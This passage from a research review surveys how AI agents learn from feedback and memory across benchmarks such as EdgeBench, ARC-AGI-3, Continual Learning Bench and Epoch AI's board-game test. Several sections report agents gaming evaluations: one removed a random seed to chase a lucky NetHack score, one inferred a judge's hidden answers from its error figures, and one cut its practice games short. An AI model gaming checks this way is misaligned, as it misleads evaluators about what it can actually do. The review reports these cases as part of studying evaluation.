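Context length also matters. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 with a context of a million tokens outscored the same model with 200,000 by 5.8 points at two hours and 4.4 points at twelve hours. Both versions could save files.

Newer models improve faster. On 18 tasks where models made similarly poor first attempts, Zhu and colleagues measured how many points each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025), and a trend line through the leading models doubles about every three months. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. Some of the faster improvement may reflect better programming or scientific knowledge rather than better use of feedback, because first attempts averaged only about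 7 points, and scores that low can hide large differences in ability.

### What the average hides

Few individual tasks follow the smooth average curve. ByteDance Seed's summary, also called *EdgeBench* (2026), shows one task with steady progress, one with fast early gains followed by a plateau, and one where the agent was stuck for hours before a breakthrough. The average is smooth because it combines 402 such runs for each model.

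In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour. The agent used the judge's breakdown to identify its model of the two merging black holes, the component with the largest weight in the total, as the main gap. It then focused on that component and raised its score from 64 to 89. Using feedback this way to decide where to search is a modest form of strategy.

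The eight game tasks come closer than the other tasks to testing strategic skill in the sense used here. They are real games that take people tens of hours to master, the agent can play many times within a run, and each playthrough differs, so it cannot simply memorise a map. Every model scored lower on games than on the benchmark as a whole. But each task has its own scoring scale, and the table gives final scores rather than improvement, so this does not show that agents learn games more slowly.

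Scores on a single game can also vary widely. In OpenTTD, a game about running a transport company, an instruction to set a goal and keep to it raised GPT-5.5's average over three runs from 28.1 to 39.8, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 11.9 to 1.2.

Some apparent progress in development versions of the tasks did not come from skill. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, compared with an average of 484. On a fluid dynamics task, another agent accumulated knowledge about the judge through small trials. It used the error figures from more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers, and got a perfect score without solving the physics. Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the affected tasks.

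### ARC-AGI-3: finding out the rules

EdgeBench agents generally know what they are supposed to produce, but agents in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, have to discover the goal themselves. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of up to seven actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, which get harder and reuse earlier rules. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players, so actions spent experimenting count against it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game with the same information as the AI.

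When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on the semi-private set, whose games ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The same model scored 62.7% on the same set in ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The 99.9% came from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compacts long conversations. The 37-point difference therefore came from what the agent retained during a game. The fairness of the higher score depends on what counts as part of the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC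 Prize's co-founder François Chollet, who had accepted general settings open to every customer but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark.

### Schema: writing the rules as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of the same name in which the agent records what it has learned as a program instead of notes. The process is a cycle of four steps. First, the agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do. Second, the harness replays every past action through the program and reports wrong predictions, which the agent then fixes. Third, the agent searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches its goal, without taking any real actions. Fourth, the harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue, so the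 harness dropped the rest of the plan and the agent had a new rule to add to the program.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. The comparison harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, also let the agent keep notes and run code.

| Model | Coding harness, public games | Schema, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
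| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In a basic harness with no tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten hardest games. The full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the search lowered it to 59.2%. Removing the check after each move lowered it most, to 52.4%. Without that check, agents took 58% of their actions after a prediction had already failed.

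However, an agent with an accurate program of the rules may still not play well, because the program can predict the result of every move and be wrong about how to win. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested several ways of combining an agent with such a program, also on the public games. Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% when it could request a program at any time, and 83.1% when the harness triggered a repair after every failed prediction, even though the automatic repairs produced much more accurate programs. Each version was run only once, so the five-point gap is only suggestive.

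Newer models no longer need the help to score highly. By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of GPT-6.2, Sol and Astra, all averaged at least 98.6% on the public games in every version that Lehmann and colleagues tested, including one with no program. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100% for about $31, compared with $2,986 for Opus 5 less than four months earlier. But these models came out after the games became public, so they may have been trained on them. Harness designers can also study the public games, so the semi-private scores are better evidence of how agents handle new games.

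The best evidence that lessons last within a run comes from MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra there for 36 hours. With Schema, it had 30 gems after 20,673 actions, compared with 23 for the same model in Codex. Early on, it learned that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 actions and at least 20 compactions later, it reached a new ice maze, added the layout to its program and found a 38-move route to the gem that worked exactly as predicted.

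The agent applied an old rule in a place it had never seen, and its program became smaller relative to the experience it explained. Both results bear on Byrnes's objection that notes store information without building knowledge. But these worlds have fixed rules that fit in a couple of thousand lines of code, which is much less than Byrnes means by a new science.

### FutureSim: revising forecasts as news arrives

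Forecasters of world events cannot rerun the past or test a rule by trying it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, after the models' training data ended. The simulation advances one day at a time, and each day the agent can search news articles up to that date, see how earlier questions turned out and revise its open forecasts.

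For each question, the agent lists possible answers with probabilities. Its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors:

score = 1 − Σ (probability given − 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not)²

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct answer and 0.3 to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.75. If it assigns 0.6 to a wrong answer and nothing to the correct one, it scores 1 − (0.36 + 1) = −0.36. An agent that makes no forecast scores 0.

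GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was correct 25% of the time. The open-weight models had negative average scores in their usual harnesses, so abstaining would have scored better. GPT-5.5 improved throughout the three months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from a weak start. Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1 made real progress only in a harness designed by Goel and colleagues, which included forecasting guidelines and regular memory updates. In early trials, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the simulation until the researchers prompted them to revise.

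An agent's forecasts can improve over time even if the agent learns nothing, because predictions get easier as an event approaches and more news comes out. A fresh copy of the agent started in March would also beat the forecasts the original made in December. To isolate learning, one would have to compare the fresh copy with the original on the same questions and with the same news.

Experience sometimes made the agents worse. Goel and colleagues found cases across models where agents treated their earlier reasoning or saved lessons as fact and then made overconfident mistakes. In 27% of its wrong final forecasts, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%.

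## Do stored memories help with later, different tasks?

The notes an agent takes during a long run concern its current task, but notes kept after the episode ends may not fit later tasks. Researchers call the effect of earlier experience on a different task "transfer". Transfer can be negative, meaning that the agent would have done better without the experience. Whether a memory helps depends on which tasks come next and on how the harness stores and retrieves what the agent learned.

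### How agents store experience

If an agent fixes bugs in the same code repository day after day, its harness could keep the whole transcript of every fix, a page of notes, or a folder of scripts that worked. The main memory designs differ in what they store, when the model reads it, and how the stored material changes.

| Design | What it stores | When the model reads it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
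| Full history | Every task, action and result | At every step | It grows until the context is full |
| Notepad | Whatever the model writes down | At every step | The model rewrites it at every step |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from each step | A few relevant facts at each new step | New facts arrive after each step |
| ACE | A playbook of lessons | During each task | The system updates the playbook after each task |
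| ReasoningBank | Strategies drawn from successes and failures | When a new task resembles an old one | New strategies arrive after each task |
| Voyager | Programs that worked | When a new task calls for a similar skill | New programs join the library |
| MemRL | Past attempts, each with a value | When an attempt is both similar and valuable | Values rise and fall with results |

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, is the oldest of the named systems. Its library suits skills that work the same way every time, such as crafting a tool, while a written strategy leaves the model more room to adapt. Keeping the full history loses nothing, but the model has to find the useful parts itself. The other designs save space by selecting or summarizing, but may leave out something that matters later.

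Most retrieval systems look for memories that resemble the current task, but a similar memory is not always a useful one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, therefore attach a number to each memory that estimates how well the agent does when it uses that memory. The system first finds similar memories and then ranks them by a mixture of similarity and value:

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × value

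After the task, it updates the value of every memory the model read:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With α set to 0.1, a success (reward 1) raises a value of 0.50 to 0.55, and a failure (reward 0) lowers it to 0.45. A memory that looks relevant but is repeatedly followed by failures falls in the ranking. The rule is crude because success on an easy task raises the value of every memory in the context, including useless ones.

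On unseen tasks, with the memory frozen, MemRL's success rate averaged 2.8 points higher than that of MemP, the best rival memory system tested. In ALFWorld, the text game set in a house, the difference was 5.8 points. So ranking memories by value helps somewhat, but this comparison doesn't measure how much either system improves on having no memory.

### Six domains with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, released by Asawa and colleagues in June 2026, makes that comparison. It has six domains, each with a sequence of problems. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the work was realistic and that an agent could learn from it. The benchmark tested twelve systems, each pairing a model with a memory design. Every system went through each sequence five times except Codex, which had a single run in most domains.

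Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest normalized gain, 25.4%. The table breaks this down by domain, using the published totals. The maximum score is 1 in every domain except the cohort studies (0.162) and poker (9.49 big blinds per hand).

| Domain | Problems | What the agent can discover | Average score without history | With history | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
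| Sales prediction | 12 | Growth rates of furniture sales in three cities | 0.43 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | Names, units and quirks of the columns | 0.16 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels have transmitters | 0.22 | 0.41 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Layout and conventions of two code repositories | 0.37 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Cohort studies | 20 | What affects survival from a fictional disease | 0.03 | 0.04 | 7% |
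| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | 2.64 | 2.83 | 3% |

Sales prediction accounts for almost half of the overall figure, and the other five domains average 16%. In sales prediction, the agent forecasts sales for all three cities, but each year it sees only one store's sales for the past year, and the older files disappear. An agent with a history has a real advantage, as an analyst would, but mainly because it has kept records and so has more data.

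Keeping records also helps in spectrum monitoring. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, and an agent can keep the silent ones on its list only if it remembers earlier scans. GPT-5.4 with full history did best on this task, where its average overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.22 to 0.51.

The result is less clear for bug fixing, where Asawa and colleagues describe the gain as minimal because Sonnet's learning curves with and without history overlap for most of the sequence. Sonnet's total improved, but four of the twelve systems fixed bugs less efficiently with their history than without it.

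### Does a more elaborate memory help?

The next table gives the normalized gain of all twelve systems. Claude Code and Codex keep one conversation and compact it when it gets too long.

| Memory design | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | – | – | – |
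| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | – | – | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – | – | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% | – | – | – |

The evidence shows no consistent advantage for systems built to manage memory over full history. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that full history beats them, but Mem0 matched full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 percentage points either way for GPT-5.4 with full history and 6 for Mem0. The most disappointing system was ACE, which cost the most, at $63 for a run through all six domains, and gained less than half as much as full history did with the same model for $18. In spectrum monitoring, ACE gained almost nothing.

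Newer models might do better, but nobody has published their scores on this benchmark. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, the newest of which, Opus 4.7, dates from April. The scores had been revised slightly, leaving Sonnet's full history and Claude Code tied at 24.1%.

### Poker

Poker, the domain that comes closest to testing strategic skill, produced some of the weakest results. The maximum was 9.49 big blinds per hand, or about 1,139 over the 120 hands. The best system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, won 343 big blinds with its history and 285 without it, a gain of about half a big blind per hand. Five of the twelve systems won less with their history than without it.

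Even the gains are hard to trust. Asawa and colleagues ran each system only once without history, and their margins of error leave out the randomness in that run. Without history, GPT-5.4 won from 65 to 142 big blinds across five harnesses. Differences in how the harnesses' instructions are worded may explain part of this range, but a gain of 20 or 30 big blinds could easily be noise.

One drop is too large to dismiss this way. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds without history and only 115 with a notepad. The cause is not clear from the totals, but it may be the order of opponents. After twenty hands against the calling station, a sensible note would be to stop bluffing. But bluffing is how to beat the cautious player who arrives at hand 61 and folds too often. An agent that applied the old note to the new opponent would give up much of its profit.

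Differences between models were also larger than most differences between memory designs. At poker, Sonnet without any history won more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 with any of the five memory designs, so what Sonnet already knew about the game made far more difference than anything an agent learned by playing.

### Stale and ignored lessons

One episode from the benchmark's sales-prediction task illustrates how agents misuse their experience. An agent twice rewrote a five-year forecast in response to its latest score. It had built up a view of long-run demand in New York and scored 0.945. It then decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame, so in the next round it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its score slipped to 0.936. The agent then decided it had predicted too few and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 to 580.

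The opposite failure occurred in the cohort studies, where an agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of clinical studies. No single study measures every relevant variable, so the agent must combine them. At the fifteenth study, the agent noticed that the data lacked the variables defining 28 of the groups. It had seen those variables in earlier studies and had relevant evidence in its notes, but it didn't use that evidence. Instead, it decided that the groups did not apply and submitted the same three survival figures for all 28. Its score was close to zero.

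The systems also differed in how much earlier experience helped when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues found that the stability share, the part of the gain present as soon as conditions change, was highest for Sonnet with a notepad. Full history and Claude Code made most of their gains after some feedback in the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability share. They improved as they saw more of the same conditions, but earlier experience helped them little when conditions changed, which is when an agent working up to something new would need it most.

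### Full records or short lessons?

A full record of a successful attempt is most useful when the next task is nearly identical. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, tested what happens when the tasks differ more. In ALFWorld, their agent practised 200 tasks of putting an object somewhere, then 200 of putting a *clean* object somewhere. They compared it with an agent that had practised only the cleaning tasks. They ran a similar experiment in BabyAI, a simple grid world, where the second set of tasks involved finding objects. The model was Qwen-Plus. The table gives success on 100 new tasks of the second, harder kind, averaged over two runs.

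| Game and type of memory | No memory | Practised only the harder tasks | Practised the easier tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, full records | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| ALFWorld, short lessons | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| BabyAI, full records | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| BabyAI, short lessons | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Full records helped more than short lessons when an agent stayed with one kind of task, but when it moved on to harder tasks, its records of easier ones hindered it. For example, a record of putting a bowl on the fridge lists finding the bowl, picking it up and putting it down. An agent that copies those steps will fail a harder task that also requires cleaning. A short lesson, such as checking countertops and tables first, applies to both tasks.

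Full records did almost all of their harm on the difficult cases. Experience of easier tasks raised success by about 5 points on the ALFWorld cleaning tasks that the agent could already do without memory, but lowered it by 26 points on those it could not do. The agent relies more on its memory when it doesn't know what to do, so a misleading memory does more damage then. This is a problem for incremental escalation, which depends on small successes helping with tasks just beyond the agent's reach. Short lessons raised success by 3 points on the same difficult cases, but that gain is small enough to be chance.

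Even with fixed weights, an agent can also lose the benefit of a lesson that is still in its memory. Hu and colleagues tried storing each short lesson separately instead of bundling the lessons from an episode together. In BabyAI, the agent's success rate on the first kind of task was 75.5% after practising it. After 200 episodes of finding objects, its success rate on that first kind of task was 65.5%, below the 70% it managed with no memory. The object-finding episodes had filled the memory with near-identical advice about exploring a grid, and retrieval kept returning this advice instead of the older lessons.

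### The order of tasks

Memory appears to help more when similar tasks are grouped together. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks came one after another and 39.6 when the same tasks came in random order. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the score fell from 48.0 to 44.3. Between 45% and 65% of the loss was recovered when the harness added new experiences to memory only in batches of five from the same kind of task.

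*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary task sequences with sequences built so that a later task can reuse part of an earlier one, such as a piece of code or evidence from a research question. On the ordinary sequences, the memory designs were hard to tell apart, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. The designs differed more clearly on the sequences built for reuse. A poor result on unrelated tasks may therefore mean only that there was nothing to transfer, but most real work does not arrive in an order designed for reuse.

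*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks in each of five domains: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks get harder, and earlier ones use skills that later ones need. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can write or revise a "skill", a document of reusable instructions. Three models worked through every domain. In 14 of the 15 model-domain pairs, the model scored higher with its accumulated experience than when it started each task afresh. The average improvement was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

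To find out whether the skills were responsible, Guan and colleagues gave two of the models the same history and feedback but no way to write skills. They tested this in three domains, with these average scores:

- 0.469 when each task started afresh
- 0.585 with history and feedback only
- 0.582 with history, feedback and a library of skills

The history closed about 22% of the gap to a perfect score, close to the best result on Continual Learning Bench, but the skill library added nothing on average. The library helped with tasks that require a fixed procedure or an exact answer and tended to hurt on open-ended ones, perhaps because the agent followed an old solution too closely. Having more skills didn't make the library more useful either. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

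Some of these gains may reflect familiarity with the test more than professional skill. GPT-5.3-Codex raised its score on short-answer healthcare questions from 32% to 86% with its weights fixed. Feedback that reveals what form an answer should take could produce an increase that large without any improvement in medical reasoning, and the experiment does not separate familiarity with the test from skill.

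### When a good lesson does harm

Suppose an online shop's customer confirms that an order should be cancelled, and the agent cancels it at once. The customer is satisfied, and the agent notes that it should cancel orders without asking again. This note will save time with the next customer who has already confirmed, but it will also lead the agent to cancel an order that a customer wanted to keep when that customer is only asking how cancellation works.

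Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that the lessons agents wrote after finishing a task often helped with similar tasks but lowered scores on tasks that looked similar and called for something different. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and errors built up as the agent saved more lessons. Checking a lesson against the episode that produced it did not prevent these errors, because the lesson was usually correct for that episode.

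Their remedy, published in November 2026, treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tries to refute it before saving it:

1. The agent writes down when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check.
2. The system applies the lesson temporarily to 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to expose misuse and 16 that the agent can already do.
3. It saves the lesson only if the average score rises by at least 3 points on the first group, no more than 5% of the second group go wrong and the third group loses no more than 1 point on average.
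4. If the lesson helps but fails in one recognizable kind of case, the system narrows the condition once and repeats the test. Otherwise it discards the lesson.

In the example, the tests designed to expose misuse would include the customer who asks about cancellation. The agent could then limit the lesson to customers who have clearly confirmed.

In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that improved their intended tasks enough to pass the first test but failed elsewhere. By these criteria, keeping every lesson that passed the first test would have saved about as many bad lessons as good ones. When Tang and colleagues removed the tests designed to expose misuse, the share of saved lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%.

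The effect on overall success is thus modest, and each lesson needs 40 test tasks whose results a program can check. Such tests are feasible for software and simulated shops, but much harder for a negotiation or a research plan. When a language model judged the lessons instead, WebArena success fell to 36.7%, lower than when the misuse tests were removed. The main results also come from older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.

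In the same comparison, ACE did better on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an agent using ACE's playbook completed 68% of goals, against 55% for an agent with worked examples in its context. Playbooks can evidently work when tasks are similar enough, so ACE's low score on Continual Learning Bench does not show that the whole approach fails.

### Results with newer models

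Newer models can write useful lessons without such strict tests. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (November 2026), GPT-5.5 handled a mixed stream of requests about subjects such as email, finance, travel and music. For each request, it had to search for the right tools among hundreds. After every 20 tasks, the model reviewed its transcripts, without access to the correct answers, and revised two lists of up to ten lessons each, one based on what had gone well and the other on what had gone badly.

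| Lessons in the context | Correct tools found | Fully correct answers | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 68.1% | 6.1 |
| From failures | 81.0% | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| From successes | 78.7% | 72.2% | 5.4 |
| Both | 81.1% | 73.2% | 5.5 |

Each condition had 720 tasks, so the improvement over no memory is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in correct answers between the three kinds of memory could be. The agent learned from its failures mostly to look for more tools, and from its successes to waste fewer steps.

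In one case, a user preparing a class wanted a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources on diversity, and an example of the word "excellent" in use. Without memory, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary, and invented plausible links. With memory, it searched separately for each part of the request and found all three tools. Splitting a request before searching is a strategy rather than a fact about any one tool, and the agent used it across unrelated subjects. This is among the better evidence that stored lessons can transfer, though the whole gain is five points and most people would think of the strategy unaided.

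The most recent models appear in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a robotics experiment also from November. A model watched one demonstration of a task and then rehearsed it in a simulator. It kept a written memory of the objects' roles, the steps and the lessons from failed attempts. A filter rejected any coordinates, so the memory could include an instruction to grasp a handle at its midpoint but not the handle's location. After a failed rehearsal, the model revised a copy of the memory, and the system accepted the revision only if it made that attempt succeed.

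With its memory frozen, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 83.6% of attempts on new scenes across 50 tasks, and 83.2% when the simulator also varied the scenes' appearance. The strongest robot controller trained in the usual way, with 50 demonstrations of each task, averaged 61.7% over the two settings. Fang and colleagues then had the model reflect on its results and write guidance for another set of unseen scenes. The model could see from the records which attempts had failed, but not why. On difficult tasks, each round of reflection turned more failures into successes than the reverse.

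New surroundings test reflection more strictly than retrying the same scene, because a remembered position would be useless. However, the comparison with trained controllers does not separate the benefit of the memory from the benefit of using a much more capable model. Each memory also covers a single task, so the robot learned to do that task in new surroundings but did not have to apply what it learned to a different one.

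## Do agents get better at a strategy game by replaying it?

Most of those experiments required an agent to carry a lesson over to a new task. Replaying one game should be easier, because the rules and goals stay the same and almost everything the agent learns is useful again. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested this since July 2026 with the board game Earthborne Rangers. The first models it tested did not improve, even over 30 playthroughs. By early December, three newer models were improving almost as much as people do.

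### The game and the test

A player of Earthborne Rangers explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and pursues missions, almost entirely by playing cards. A full campaign covers 20 to 25 in-game days, but the benchmark, EBR-bench, uses only the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* counts 21 possible objectives in those five days (missions, rewards and notable events). The agent has to discover these objectives itself.

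For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham (2026) wanted a game that models play badly at first but could plausibly master. They chose Earthborne Rangers, which is obscure enough that a model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies during training. The game involves little spatial reasoning, so weak vision is unlikely to be the main cause of a low score. It also combines long-term decisions, such as which cards to put in the deck, with turn-by-turn tactics. They treat learning the game as a stand-in for learning a job or working out new science.

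In the original version, each agent played the five days 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and it could keep notes. It was told that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count, so the first 8 or 24 were practice. Each playthrough was so long that the harness compacted the context several times, so lessons could carry over to the next playthrough only through the agent's notes or the compaction summaries.

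### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all had roughly flat scores over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the start. Ou and Burnham guessed that a person new to the game would complete between 0 and 8 objectives the first time, usually near the low end, so the models probably began ahead of most beginners.

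Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up some of its practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could, in order to reach the ones that counted.

The agents' main tactical weakness was handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. When a player suffers fatigue, cards move from the top of their deck to a separate pile, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. The remaining cards are therefore the player's health, time and resources at once.

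| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

These figures fit a simple formula. A deck has 24 cards, and if ordinary play uses up one card per round, then

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

Over five days the expert gets about 75 rounds and the models about 39, so the models have roughly half as much time to complete objectives. An agent that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.35, halfway to the expert's level, would have gained two and a half rounds a day. Experts keep fatigue low by using little effort to deal with a threatening animal or obstacle before they go after an objective. The agents often went straight for the objective, took avoidable fatigue and left useful resources unused.

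The choice of deck matters at least as much, because the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Players choose from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 broad types of deck. An agent could have tried most of them in its 24 practice playthroughs, with no penalty for a bad result. Yet every model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and at least one model never tried a second. Newer models did not explore more, as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Incremental escalation requires low-stakes trials, which the agents had but mostly used to repeat the same type of deck.

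An agent's choice of practice seems to matter in other games too. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives models one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score is how many practice games it plays against the strongest opponents. This correlation may not be causal, since better models may also choose better practice.

### Poor notes or poor use of notes?

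An agent might fail to learn because it writes poor notes, or because it cannot act on good ones. To find out which, Ou and Burnham gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. They considered this a modest effect for something close to an answer key.

Later in July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and sets out the steps to a high score, and the new guide had a larger effect. Results with the first guide had therefore understated how well the models could use written advice, perhaps because general tips still leave an agent to work out a plan. Ou and Burnham had wondered whether there would be a period when agents could play better with someone else's notes but could not write such notes themselves. The result with the second guide suggests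 that the models of mid-2026 were in that period.

Ou and Burnham also tried letting agents run code and replacing their simple harness with Claude Code or Codex. Neither change made a significant difference in these informal trials. They concluded that models were still fairly limited by what their training covered, but noted that focused training on such games would probably help.

### Measuring practice separately from a good start

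The launch results rested on only one to three runs per model, too few to rule out a small gain. From 27 July, Epoch AI ran each model at least ten times and added a comparison similar to the one Asawa and colleagues use in Continual Learning Bench. One copy of the agent gets ten playthroughs. Another gets only two, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately. Then:

learning score = (best of the last two playthroughs out of ten) − (best of two playthroughs without practice)

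Both scores take the better of two results, so any boost from luck should roughly cancel out. The measure misses some learning, because the copy without practice can still use notes from its first playthrough during its second.

The more careful test confirmed the original finding. At the end of July, every learning score was negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI also ran agents for 18 playthroughs, but the extra practice had little effect, and Epoch AI dropped these runs in September.

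Changing when the harness compacted the context made a larger difference for some models. When Epoch AI lowered the threshold from about 90% of the context window to 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points (2.8 objectives), while Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9 points (2.5 objectives). The scores of three other models changed by less than one objective. A model's score can therefore depend on how its harness manages memory, even when practice doesn't improve it.

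Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the benchmark at the end of July. It praised the game as a test but found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It thought the setup was holding the agents back, and suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI agreed that the benchmark probably does not measure the most that agents could learn, but declined the suggestion because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

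### One overpowered card

Scores stayed mediocre until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card, according to the summary of the October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it could be.

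Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and removed it from the reference materials. It also tested several other leading models without the card and found no significant change in their scores, so only Astra seems to have depended on it. Astra's leaderboard score now comes from games played without the card.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Astra's discovery a creative way to break the benchmark. It was also good strategy, because choosing a deck around a powerful card is a plan that brings benefits over many turns. The rules allowed it, and Epoch AI's best human player had used the card too. Astra won the actual game, whereas an agent exploited an early version of *EdgeBench* by working out the judge's hidden answers without solving the physics problem.

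Astra may have learned this skill through practice, by noticing during one playthrough that the card saved a lot of fatigue, writing this down and building its next deck around it. Or it may have seen the possibility as soon as it read the card database, in which case practice added nothing. A perfect final score is compatible with both explanations. Testing a copy limited to two playthroughs would help distinguish them, because if it also scored 21, Astra did not need eight practice games to find the trick.

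The skill is also narrow. A player who relies on the card needs few of the game's other skills, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well Astra manages fatigue or plans a route. Epoch AI said it imposed the ban because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

The episode also suggests that incremental escalation can be uneven, because one discovery can be worth many small improvements. Earlier models had used the same card to little effect, so their results gave little warning that a newer model would get perfect scores with it.

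Epoch AI also introduced a multi-agent harness in September to address the agents' tendency to repeat one strategy. A head agent can play the game itself or delegate to up to four subagents, which play separate games at the same time. The subagents can try different decks and exchange messages with the head agent. The harness locks the scored playthroughs until all the practice games have finished, so no subagent can use up a scored attempt early.

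A team could score higher because it explores more, without any member learning more from a given game. If the head agent compared the results and chose a better deck, that would still be a form of learning for the whole system. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses single agents, which separates the two effects.

### The first clear gains

By October some agents were learning from practice even on this measure. In one experimental setting, Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models completed between two and three more.

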